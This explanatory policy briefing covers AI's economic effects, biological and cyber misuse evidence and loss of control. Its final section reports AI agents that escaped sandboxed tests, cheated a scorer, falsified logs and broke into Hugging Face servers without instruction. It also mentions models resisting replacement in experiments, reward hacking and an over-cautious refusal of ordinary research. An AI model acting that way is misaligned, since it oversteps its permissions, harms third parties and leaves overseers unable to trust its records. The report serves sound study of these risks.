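Each task counts in proportion to its value in the economy. The best-known estimate is by the Nobel-winning economist Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. He started from research suggesting that AI could affect about 20 per cent of tasks, and that firms would find it worthwhile to automate 23 per cent of those within ten years, which is 4.6 per cent of all tasks (0.20 × 0.23). Two experiments, on writing and on customer support, suggested that AI saves about 27 per cent of labour costs. Labour accounts for a little over half the cost of these tasks, so AI would cut their total cost by about 14.4 per cent.

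4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

Some articles give 0.71 per cent instead, which comes from an earlier draft quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Both figures are total gains over ten years, or about 0.07 per cent a year. Output would rise more, by 1.1 to 1.6 per cent over the decade according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, because firms would also invest more in equipment.

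The table shows the effect of larger inputs, and how much each gain would be worth per year after ten years to an economy that produces £1 trillion.

| | Share of tasks | Cost saving | Gain over ten years | Worth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | £6.6 billion |
| Larger saving | 4.6% | 30% | 1.4% | £14 billion |
| Larger share | 40% | 14.4% | 5.8% | £58 billion |
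| Both | 40% | 30% | 12% | £120 billion |

People who get the first answer and people who get the last use the same arithmetic but disagree about the inputs, mostly the share of tasks. A gain of 12 per cent would add about 1.1 percentage points a year to American productivity growth, which has averaged about 2 per cent since 1947.

Acemoglu's share now looks too low. The 23 per cent comes from a study of image-recognition systems, which firms had to build separately for each use, while one general-purpose model can do many jobs. The estimate of which tasks AI could affect dates from 2023, when models were far weaker. But his figure for the saving could be too high. He argued that the early experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn, and that it would save less on work that depends on context and has no clear measure of success. METR's finding that agents do worse on messy tasks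 supports his argument.

Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) combined Acemoglu's method with an adoption timetable based on how earlier technologies spread, and estimated a gain of about 1.5 per cent by 2035. It also made a very preliminary estimate that AI could reduce American budget deficits by $400 billion between 2026 and 2035. The paper recommends caution because there was so little data, so it is too early for a finance minister to commit that money.

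Recent growth figures don't settle the argument. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reported that the American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. Much of the AI-related growth came from building data centres, and investment in computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4 per cent. That kind of growth can happen before AI makes anyone more productive, and would stop if companies stopped building. Data centres also crowded out home building.

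Output per hour is a better measure of what AI does for the people who use it. It rose 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter, close to the long-run average, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives an average of 2.2 per cent a year since late 2019, up from 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019. AI may have contributed to that increase, but the first three years of the later period came before ChatGPT was released.

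### If AI could do every task

The task-based formula works for modest changes. Models of full automation cover the case in which machines can do everything people do, including building more machines. The number of workers then no longer limits the economy. Suppose every £1 of machines produces £0.50 of output a year, the economy reinvests 40 per cent of that output, and a tenth of the machines wear out each year. Reinvestment adds 20 per cent to the stock of machines each year and wear removes 10 per cent, so the economy grows by 10 per cent a year, more than three times the American average since 1947. If better technology doubled what each machine produced, growth would reach 30 per cent.

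These rates depend on assumptions that are each open to doubt. Machines need land, energy and minerals, and power stations need approval. The most important assumption is that AI can do every task. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, output could rise at most tenfold, even if AI did the rest instantly and for free. If people had to do half of it, output could at most double. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models such bottlenecks and finds that growth would speed up, but slowly.

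Research in 2025 and 2026 has given better answers about how fast firms adopt AI and how much the remaining human tasks would hold the economy back. It has not shown whether AI could ever do every task, since no existing system can.

### Are young people losing jobs to AI?

The most worrying evidence comes from American payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. It ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could speed up, then compared how employment in them changed between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026.

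Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. If each group had started with 100 workers, the first would have ended with about 89 and the second with about 110. The headline figure of 19 per cent is the gap between those two numbers, not the share of young people who lost their jobs. Firms hired fewer young people, and those who had jobs were no more likely to leave. Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose.

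The decline was concentrated in occupations in which people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Where people mostly use it to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising. This pattern is some of the best evidence that AI is partly responsible, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have proved it. Their estimates shrink when they allow for other differences between occupations:

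| What the comparison allows for | Gap between the most and least exposed fifths, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 percentage points |
| Remote work | 15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 |
| Both of these and interest rates | 8, which could be due to chance |

It is hard to tell whether the estimate should allow for education. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, in which case the smaller figure, which allows for education, is closer to the truth. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at university, allowing for education removes part of AI's effect from the estimate.

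A competing explanation is that remote work has made beginners harder to train and supervise. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Jobs that people can do from home are mostly the same jobs that AI can help with, so researchers who look at only one factor can easily attribute the other's effects to it. Analysed separately, remote work and AI each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When Lambert and Schindler analysed them together, the effect of remote work remained and most of the AI effect disappeared.

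The timing also favours remote work over AI as an explanation. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that the relative fall in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting* (2026) describes a study in which new workers in jobs suited to remote work earned less than others, while jobs exposed to AI showed no consistent harm.

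However, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to the payroll data, it accounted for only 3 of the 18 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted young employees, while Lambert and Schindler measured the junior share of new hires, which can fall simply because firms hire more experienced people. Lambert and Schindler's data also end in 2025, while the payroll data run to mid-2026, so Lambert and Schindler could have missed an effect that grew as AI agents improved.

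European results conflict too. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that full-time employment of Germans aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations has fallen by 14 per cent since late 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. The ifo institute, which published the figures, warned that an ageing population and longer training could explain part of the fall. Eurofound, an EU agency, found no disproportionate harm to the young across the Union. Between 2022 and 2025, the rate at which people started new jobs fell from 17.9 to 15.9 per cent for the young and from 10.2 to 8.9 per cent for people aged 30 to 49, a slightly larger fall in relative terms.

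Of these studies, only the Danish one has data on which employers had adopted AI. Humlum and Vestergaard also found fewer young people in exposed occupations, but the decline was no greater at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. This is strong evidence against the simple explanation that firms buy chatbots and stop hiring graduates. It is weaker evidence against the explanation that all firms are hiring less because they expect AI to do the work soon, since a comparison between firms can't detect something that they all do. The data also end in December 2024, before agents became common.

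*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no spike in unemployment among new graduates in the United States in June, July or August 2026, even after adding those who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

A minister can therefore rule out mass unemployment from AI so far. She can also take seriously a decline in openings for young people in some office jobs, at least in America and Germany. AI is a plausible cause of part of the decline, but nobody yet knows how much, and the remedy depends on the answer. If remote work is to blame, employers could bring trainees into the office more often. If AI is replacing beginners, better supervision won't bring their jobs back, and the country may run short of experienced staff in ten years.

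### Workers, owners and countries

When AI makes work cheaper, the saving can go to workers as higher pay, to owners as profit, to customers as lower prices, or to the company that supplies the AI. The task-based calculation estimates only the total saving, not how it is divided among these groups.

Faster growth doesn't guarantee that pay keeps up. According to The Tribune, American workers' share of output fell to 53 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Over the year, output per hour rose 2.1 per cent, while hourly pay after inflation rose 1 per cent. AI doesn't explain all of this, because labour's share had been falling for decades before chatbots existed. In Denmark, most chatbot users earned no more than similar non-users. The exceptions were those who moved to a new occupation. Their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers',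 though people who change jobs often earn more anyway.

How the gains are divided between countries depends largely on who owns the AI. Suppose a Portuguese accounting firm saves €10,000 a year in staff time and pays an American company €4,000 for the software. Portugal keeps €6,000, and less if the supplier raises its price once the firm depends on it. Computing power is concentrated in the United States and China, so most countries will be in Portugal's position. They can still gain a great deal, as most countries did from computers they didn't invent. The United Nations panel found that adoption in poorer countries lags far behind, and that access isn't enough without skills, data and working institutions. A finance minister's forecast should therefore deduct payments to foreign suppliers from the gains, and a health minister should ask whether a clinic has reliable electricity before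 buying it an AI system.

### Data that could settle the dispute

Much of the argument about jobs persists because most countries don't record which employers use AI. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining* makes collecting this data the priority. A government could copy Denmark's method by surveying a random sample of workplaces every year and linking the answers to tax and payroll records. The same survey should cover both AI and remote work, and whether staff have AI do tasks for them or help them do the tasks themselves.

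Officials could then sort employers into four groups. Suppose the junior share of new hires had changed as follows, in percentage points:

| | Little remote work | Much remote work |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | −1 | −5 |
| Uses AI | −2 | −6 |

In this invented example, remote work is associated with an extra 4-point fall in the junior share, and AI with an extra 1-point fall. If employers with AI and little remote work had instead cut their junior share by 5 points, AI would be the more likely cause.

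Annual surveys are slow, but Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a dashboard that tracks American employment every month by age and exposure to AI. A tax authority that receives monthly payroll data could publish the same breakdown for a whole country and show hires and departures separately. Some of the money should also go towards measuring prices and profits, because employment figures can't show who receives the savings.

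Employers who choose AI differ from those who don't, so even excellent records leave some doubt about whether AI caused the difference in their results. A government can remove much of that doubt within its own offices. If it plans to give an AI system to 200 job centres over two years, it can draw lots to decide which 100 get it first, then compare waiting times, mistakes, staff hours and the number of trainees hired between the two groups. This costs little more than buying the system, and would produce far better evidence on public services than asking officials how many minutes they saved.

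### Why the results may not carry over to AGI

All this evidence concerns AI that does some tasks while people do the rest. Workers whose tasks disappeared usually found others, often in occupations that hadn't existed before. The United Nations panel notes that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new since 1945. On a small scale, the Danish chatbot users also moved to other tasks, spending the time they saved on other work. But AGI, by definition, could do nearly all of that other work too. Acemoglu already asks where new tasks for people will come from, and AGI might learn a new occupation before a displaced worker could retrain for it.

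In Korinek and Suh's model (*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, 2024), wages can keep rising for ever if there are always harder tasks that only people can do. If there is a limit to how hard tasks get and machines reach it, wages collapse even as output grows. Wages can also rise for years before they fall, so rising wages in the early years of automation would not show which path an economy was on.

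The benefits may not carry over either. AGI might find treatments that no narrow system could, but patients would still have to wait for clinical trials, and hospitals would still need nurses unless robots improved as well. If wages did collapse, people would live on what they owned or on what the state paid them. A government that raises most of its revenue by taxing wages would then need another source, while more people depended on its payments.

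## Answering "Could it help people do great harm?"

A model that helps a biologist look for treatments could also help someone start an epidemic, and a model that finds weaknesses in a bank's software could help a thief. Governments worry most about biological and chemical weapons and attacks on computer networks, because a few people with the right help could harm many others. Nobody can ethically test whether AI helps people make a weapon, so researchers test parts of the process and disagree about what the results imply.

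### From a model's knowledge to real harm

Someone who wanted to cause mass harm with biology would have to plan the work, obtain materials and a place to use them, succeed in the laboratory, release the result, and avoid arrest throughout. A cyberattacker would have to get into a network, reach something valuable, avoid detection by security staff, and do damage that the victim can't quickly repair.

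Help from AI matters most at the step where attackers usually fail. Suppose an attack has three steps, which succeed 50, 10 and 20 per cent of the time. The overall chance of success is 1 per cent (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2). If AI makes the first step certain, the overall chance rises to only 2 per cent. If it raises the second step from 10 to 50 per cent, the overall chance rises to 5 per cent. An adviser therefore needs to know which step each piece of evidence covers.

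| Kind of evidence | What it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer tests | Knowledge and planning | Whether a person could use the answers |
| Expert red-teaming (specialists try to get dangerous help from a model) | Knowledge, planning and the model's safeguards | Whether a beginner would know what to ask |
| Uplift studies | The task that participants attempt | All the other steps |
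| Simulated exercises | A sequence of steps against an imitation target | How real defenders would respond |
| Recorded incidents | The whole chain | What would have happened without AI |

### What the models know about biology

Question-and-answer tests give the most alarming results. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. According to the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22 per cent on parts of it. Beginners with AI help scored 28 per cent, and the latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent on their own.

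The beginners' score comes from *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (2026), an experiment that covered several tests of this kind. Across them, beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Nearly 90 per cent said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The models often did better alone than when beginners used them, which suggests that people failed to ask for the best answer or didn't recognise it.

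Red-teaming also produces worrying stories. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises a New York Times report in which David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said a chatbot volunteered steps he had not thought to ask about. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real harm. That reply is only partly convincing. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Jasper Götting of SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the virology test, who sees a stark difference between getting everything in one answer and searching for the pieces, probably without success. But Relman could tell which suggestions were sound because he has spent a career in the field.

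### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this knowledge helps beginners who have to do the work by hand. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The other 76 had only the internet.

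All participants received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI, but no biology teaching. They attempted five tasks that stand in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. Experts and superforecasters had predicted 27 and 12 per cent. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without AI. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, but the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.

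Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95 per cent interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely. The pooled estimate is weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

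Two months before the trial appeared, the British government made a much stronger claim. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in a press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work once out of their reach. A minister who had read only that would have expected the AI group to do far better than it did.

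### Four people against five

If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have come out ahead. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

Suppose AI really doubles a beginner's chance of completing the core tasks, from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. With 76 people in each group, about five would succeed without AI and ten with it, on average. But luck typically moves the gap between two such groups by three or four people either way, so a true gap of five would often be invisible. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, and for that the expected gap has to be about 2.8 times as large as the typical effect of luck. The number of people needed in each group is then

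*n* = 2.8² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with AI. For a doubling from 6.6 per cent:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.066² ≈ 320

The trial would have needed about 640 people, more than four times as many as it had. Hong and colleagues used a statistical test that detects only improvement, which lowers the number needed to about 250 per group. They calculated that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They had planned for a much larger effect, a rise from 18.8 to 40.4 per cent, and the work was harder than they or their advisers expected.

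The trial is more useful for questions about large effects. The health minister who was considering compulsory safety tests wanted to know whether AI would raise beginners' success rate by 20 percentage points. About 50 people per group are enough to detect such a rise from a starting rate of 6.6 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from roughly 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better, so the minister can conclude that the models of mid-2025 do not raise beginners' success rate on these tasks by 20 points.

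She can't conclude that the models were harmless, because a doubling still fits the results. An adviser could frighten her with the 1.4 or reassure her with four against five, but both figures come from the same 153 people and are compatible with no effect. Participants also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the trial covered only biology, so it provides no evidence about chemical weapons.

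### Would newer models help more?

The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and no laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to be public. There is some reason to think such a trial would find a larger effect. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' chats and notebooks to find where they went wrong. One task began with choosing the right ingredients from a list, which needs only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but only 12 finished the task, which suggested that the main problem was a lack of practical laboratory skill.

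But many of the 56 had ordered both right and wrong ingredients, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used the right ingredients and the right method. If the 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate for the manual part was 41 per cent rather than 21. The models had often given bad advice about which ingredients to use, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes.

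The 41 per cent figure may be too high for beginners in general, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. Still, the reanalysis weakens the most reassuring interpretation of the trial, that the AI advice was good but beginners couldn't carry it out.

A new trial would be affordable. One of the organisers wrote in a post for METR (2026) that the first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. If costs rose in proportion to the number of participants, a trial with 640 people would cost about $8 million, but it should cost less because most of the costs are fixed. The post proposes a trial every six months, because companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new frontier models came out while the first trial was running.

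The choice of task affects the number of participants needed even more. To detect a 1.4-fold improvement, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group if 6.6 per cent of beginners can already do the task, but only about 90 if half can. Easier tasks therefore allow smaller trials, although success at one is weaker evidence that a person could complete the whole sequence. AI might also help trained biologists in ways that a trial with beginners can't reveal, but trials with experts would be harder to run because there are fewer experts to recruit and no agreed way to mark original research.

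### Is knowledge the hard part?

Sceptics think AI gives attackers instructions they already had. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, pointed out that instructions have been published for decades, and argued that biologists learn their trade as plumbers and surgeons do, by practising for years beside someone more experienced. If so, AI mainly helps attackers find instructions, a step at which they seldom fail.

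Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, replied that such arguments lump easy skills together with hard ones. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without a teacher, and can learn to follow a laboratory procedure in weeks to months. They say that learning to diagnose a failure nobody has written about takes years, but they don't think the simplest kinds of misuse require that skill.

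Both sides can find support in the trial. More than half of the beginners without AI grew cells, although many experts had assumed that this skill depends on personal teaching. Yet 94 per cent of all participants failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks. A determined attacker could spend much longer, but would also have to do everything the trial left out.

The record of past attacks is only partly reassuring. Successful biological attacks are extremely rare, and Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a weapons project by itself. A common explanation for the rarity is that people who want to commit such an attack seldom have the skill. Amodei fears that AI will supply the skill, which would make the record a poor guide to the future. The sceptics are probably right about the models that beginners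 used in 2025, but they have much less evidence about current models.

### Break-ins at an imaginary company

Evidence about cyberattacks is stronger, because researchers can watch a model attack an imitation network, which the British AI Security Institute (AISI) calls a *cyber range*. In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that the figure had risen to 6 in 10 by May, though with so few attempts the rise could easily be luck.

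Luck can't explain the results the institute published on 1 December. Its newest range, "Zero Energy", imitates a research company's network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that weren't interrupted. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The fastest run took five hours, while the median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

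The simulation made the attack easier than a real one in several ways, most of which appear in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026):

- No security team, human or AI, was watching the network or responding to alarms.
- The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against helping with attacks.
- It had also switched off some standard Windows protections, because they didn't work well in the simulation.
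- A mistake in the set-up let the models reach internal systems without breaking in from outside first.

Other differences could have made the test harder or easier than attacking a real company. The imaginary company lacked cloud services, which may be harder to attack, but it also lacked old equipment and real users, and neglected equipment and careless staff are often easier targets. A skilled person directing the model might also have done better than the model alone. For these reasons the institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

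Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that, according to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. The centre also said that the imaginary network may have been more secure than many real ones. A minister can safely assume that today's best models, without their safeguards, could take over a small company's unmonitored network from the inside. Nobody has published good evidence of how often they would succeed on a monitored one.

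Recorded attacks don't fill that gap yet. In late November an attack on Britain's benefits department left millions of claimants unable to use many online services for days. The press called it AI-assisted, but the government had not said who was responsible, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. "AI-assisted" can mean that a criminal used a chatbot to polish an email or that an agent ran the whole operation. Investigators would help by publishing which steps the AI carried out. (Attacks that agents begin without instructions are a separate problem, of control.)

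### Do defenders gain as much?

Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses first, so sceptics expect a rough balance. They may be right in the long run, but repairs take time. If an attacker's model can exploit a weakness within 15 hours and a hospital takes 30 days to install a repair, the hospital is exposed for most of the month, even if both sides have equally good AI. The National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to deal with weaknesses within hours, but a government department that runs 30-year-old software will struggle to do that.

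Biological defence is slower still, because new vaccines need testing and manufacture. Britain is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The lab will get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, largely as access to their models, according to the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. It would also be useful in a natural epidemic, so the case for it doesn't depend on who is right about AI and weapons.

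### Persuasion and fraud

Researchers can test persuasion more directly than weapons-making, because an experiment can include the whole act of persuading someone. They ask people for their opinion on a political question, let an AI system argue with some of them, and ask everyone again. METR's post lists trials of political persuasion among several large 2025 studies whose results were messier than benchmarks had suggested. But participants have agreed to listen, unlike most voters. A change of opinion may also fade before election day, so in the better trials researchers ask again weeks later.

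AI can increase fraud without being especially persuasive. Suppose a fraudster needs ten minutes to write a personal message, and one recipient in 500 loses £1,000. Each message brings in £2 on average, so he makes £12 an hour. If AI writes equally persuasive messages for a penny each, he can send thousands a day and make nearly £2 on every one. A trial that found AI no more persuasive than a person would not rule out this increase. Counts of victims and losses are better evidence, and police forces and banks already collect them.

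### What a developer's threshold certifies

Leading developers publish *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. OpenAI rates both Astra models at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that the behaviour AISI observed supports the rating. The rating is more convincing than most because a body outside the company tested the models.

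Ratings for biology are harder to interpret. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons. They had not shown that the models would give such help. When models scored below experts on question-and-answer tests, a company could argue that its model was too weak to matter. That argument no longer worked once models outscored the experts, although a beginner using one might still fail in the laboratory. A company that reports that its model has not crossed a risk threshold has shown only that its own tests did not find the ability in the version it tested.

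A threshold also describes what a model can do, which is different from what a criminal can get it to do. OpenAI responded to the Zero Energy results by saying that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards. The British government reported in December 2025 that its testers needed several hours to find a general way round a model's safeguards, up from minutes for an earlier generation. But they found some way round the safeguards of every system they tested.

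Stricter safeguards also block legitimate work. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 refused an ordinary research question about preparing patients' samples, while four models that anyone can download answered it. An expert gave the best of those answers 85 per cent and gave Anthropic's older Opus 5 75 per cent. The test covered only one question, marked by one person, but it illustrates a limit of any single company's threshold. The refusal denied the researcher a useful tool but would not have stopped someone with worse intentions from using one of the other models.

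Companies choose their own thresholds, usually do the testing themselves and can revise the rules later. Before the health minister relies on a company's threshold, she should ask which version of the model the company tested, whether the safeguards were on, whether outsiders repeated the tests, and what the company has to do if the model crosses the threshold.

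## Answering "Could people lose control of it?"

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI had shut them down by the end of the month. *Loss of control* usually means something worse, where AI systems act outside anyone's control and control is hard or impossible to regain. The agents in the break-in did act outside anyone's control, but control was not hard to regain.

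An adviser can split the minister's question into three parts, because people would lose control of a system only if it could escape control and stay out of reach (capability), it tended to try (disposition), and nobody could stop it (circumstances). A more capable system is also harder to stop, so an adviser who becomes more worried about capability should usually become more worried about circumstances too.

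### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one particular weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. Tens of thousands of agents worked on these tasks in separate, sealed-off computing environments. Many of the tasks were impossible, which the test's designers had not intended.

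According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. They shared ways to cheat, reached the internet and found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. From 11 July they worked their way into Hugging Face's own systems. OpenAI reported that they ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

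Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the attack public on 16 July, before the company knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI identified them as its own five days later, and published its main findings in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) on the same day as METR's report. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, summarised a longer account that Hugging Face had published in late July. The three organisations saw different parts of the incident:

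| | What it could examine | What the agents appeared to be after | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | A log of more than 17,000 actions | Exploring what they could do, without trying to break things | Saw the attack from the victim's side |
| OpenAI | Its own systems and training records | Ways to cheat on the test, including ready-made solutions | Was investigating its own failure |
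| METR | About 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning | Mostly information about how the test was scored | Had six days, and relied on AI to read most of the material |

### Could a system do it?

To escape for good, a system would have to get out of its enclosure, keep running on computers that its developer can't switch off, and avoid or defeat attempts to find it. The July agents got out of their enclosure, and simulated attacks by the British AI Security Institute suggest that the best models can take over a poorly watched network. But the agents still depended on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them by ending their runs and locking away the model.

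Together, the agents probably achieved more than one could have alone. Some coordinated the work, and others tested ideas or built shared tools. When one found a way into Hugging Face, hundreds switched to the attack within hours. A developer that tests one copy of a model at a time could therefore underestimate what a thousand copies can do together.

The agents' limits were just as clear. Most of the actions that Hugging Face recorded were unsuccessful. Agents impersonated each other by accident and interfered with each other's work. One announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. They also misjudged the scorer, the program that marked their work. They had worked out the correct answers early on but expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version didn't check for this, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

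The incident is therefore poor evidence that AGI is close. The agents were very good at finding weaknesses in software and bad at judging whether that was worth doing. But the incident does show that a developer can lose track of its systems, at least for a while, without building anything like AGI.

### Would it tend to?

The main theoretical argument that people could lose control is older than large language models. Whatever goal a system pursues, it can usually achieve more with extra computing power, money or access, and it achieves nothing further once someone switches it off. A capable system might therefore resist control without malice, because control gets in the way of its task. The argument applies most strongly to a system that pursues one goal at any cost. Theory can't determine how closely a real system will resemble that, because it depends on how developers train the system.

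In laboratory demonstrations, researchers typically invent a situation, such as one in which an AI office assistant learns from an email that the company is about to replace it, and record what the model does. In some published experiments, models have lied or tried to prevent the replacement. These results prove that such behaviour is possible, but they are a poor guide to how common it would be outside the laboratory, because researchers often search for a situation that produces it.

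The records from July allow a rough check of the theory. METR used an AI system to sort the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined the attack. Of these, 97 mentioned the scorer, 89 mentioned solutions or other agents' past attempts, and 66 mentioned access or login details that might be generally useful. METR's staff didn't have time to check the sorting carefully, so the exact counts may be unreliable. As the theory predicts, agents gathered access before they had a clear use for it. But many did not protect their own runs, and some accepted almost certain failure at their own task so that the others could learn from an experiment.

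Forlini wrote in July that the agents may not even have considered their work cheating. METR's later reading of their reasoning contradicts this. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one gave its reason for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it". In about 1,300 records, METR found three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a person, and none in which an agent did. But some agents refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data because it considered the plan manipulative.

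At least 20 per cent of the agents in METR's data showed an interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7 per cent succeeded in small trials. They reasoned about deceiving the automatic scorer, and very rarely about hiding anything from people. The clearest exceptions were the harmless-sounding descriptions that agents attached to malicious files they sent to Hugging Face. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors use, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. The two organisations may define tampering differently, since METR found false entries but no agent that had succeeded in rewriting older ones.

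OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to training. Developers reward a model when it completes a task, and a model can earn the reward in a way they did not intend, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. Developers can try to correct such a tendency, but they first have to notice that they are rewarding it.

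METR's investigation did not cover how the tendency arose or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR wants future investigations to answer both questions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A minister would need those answers before drawing conclusions about other models.

### Would anyone be able to stop it?

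OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before it did:

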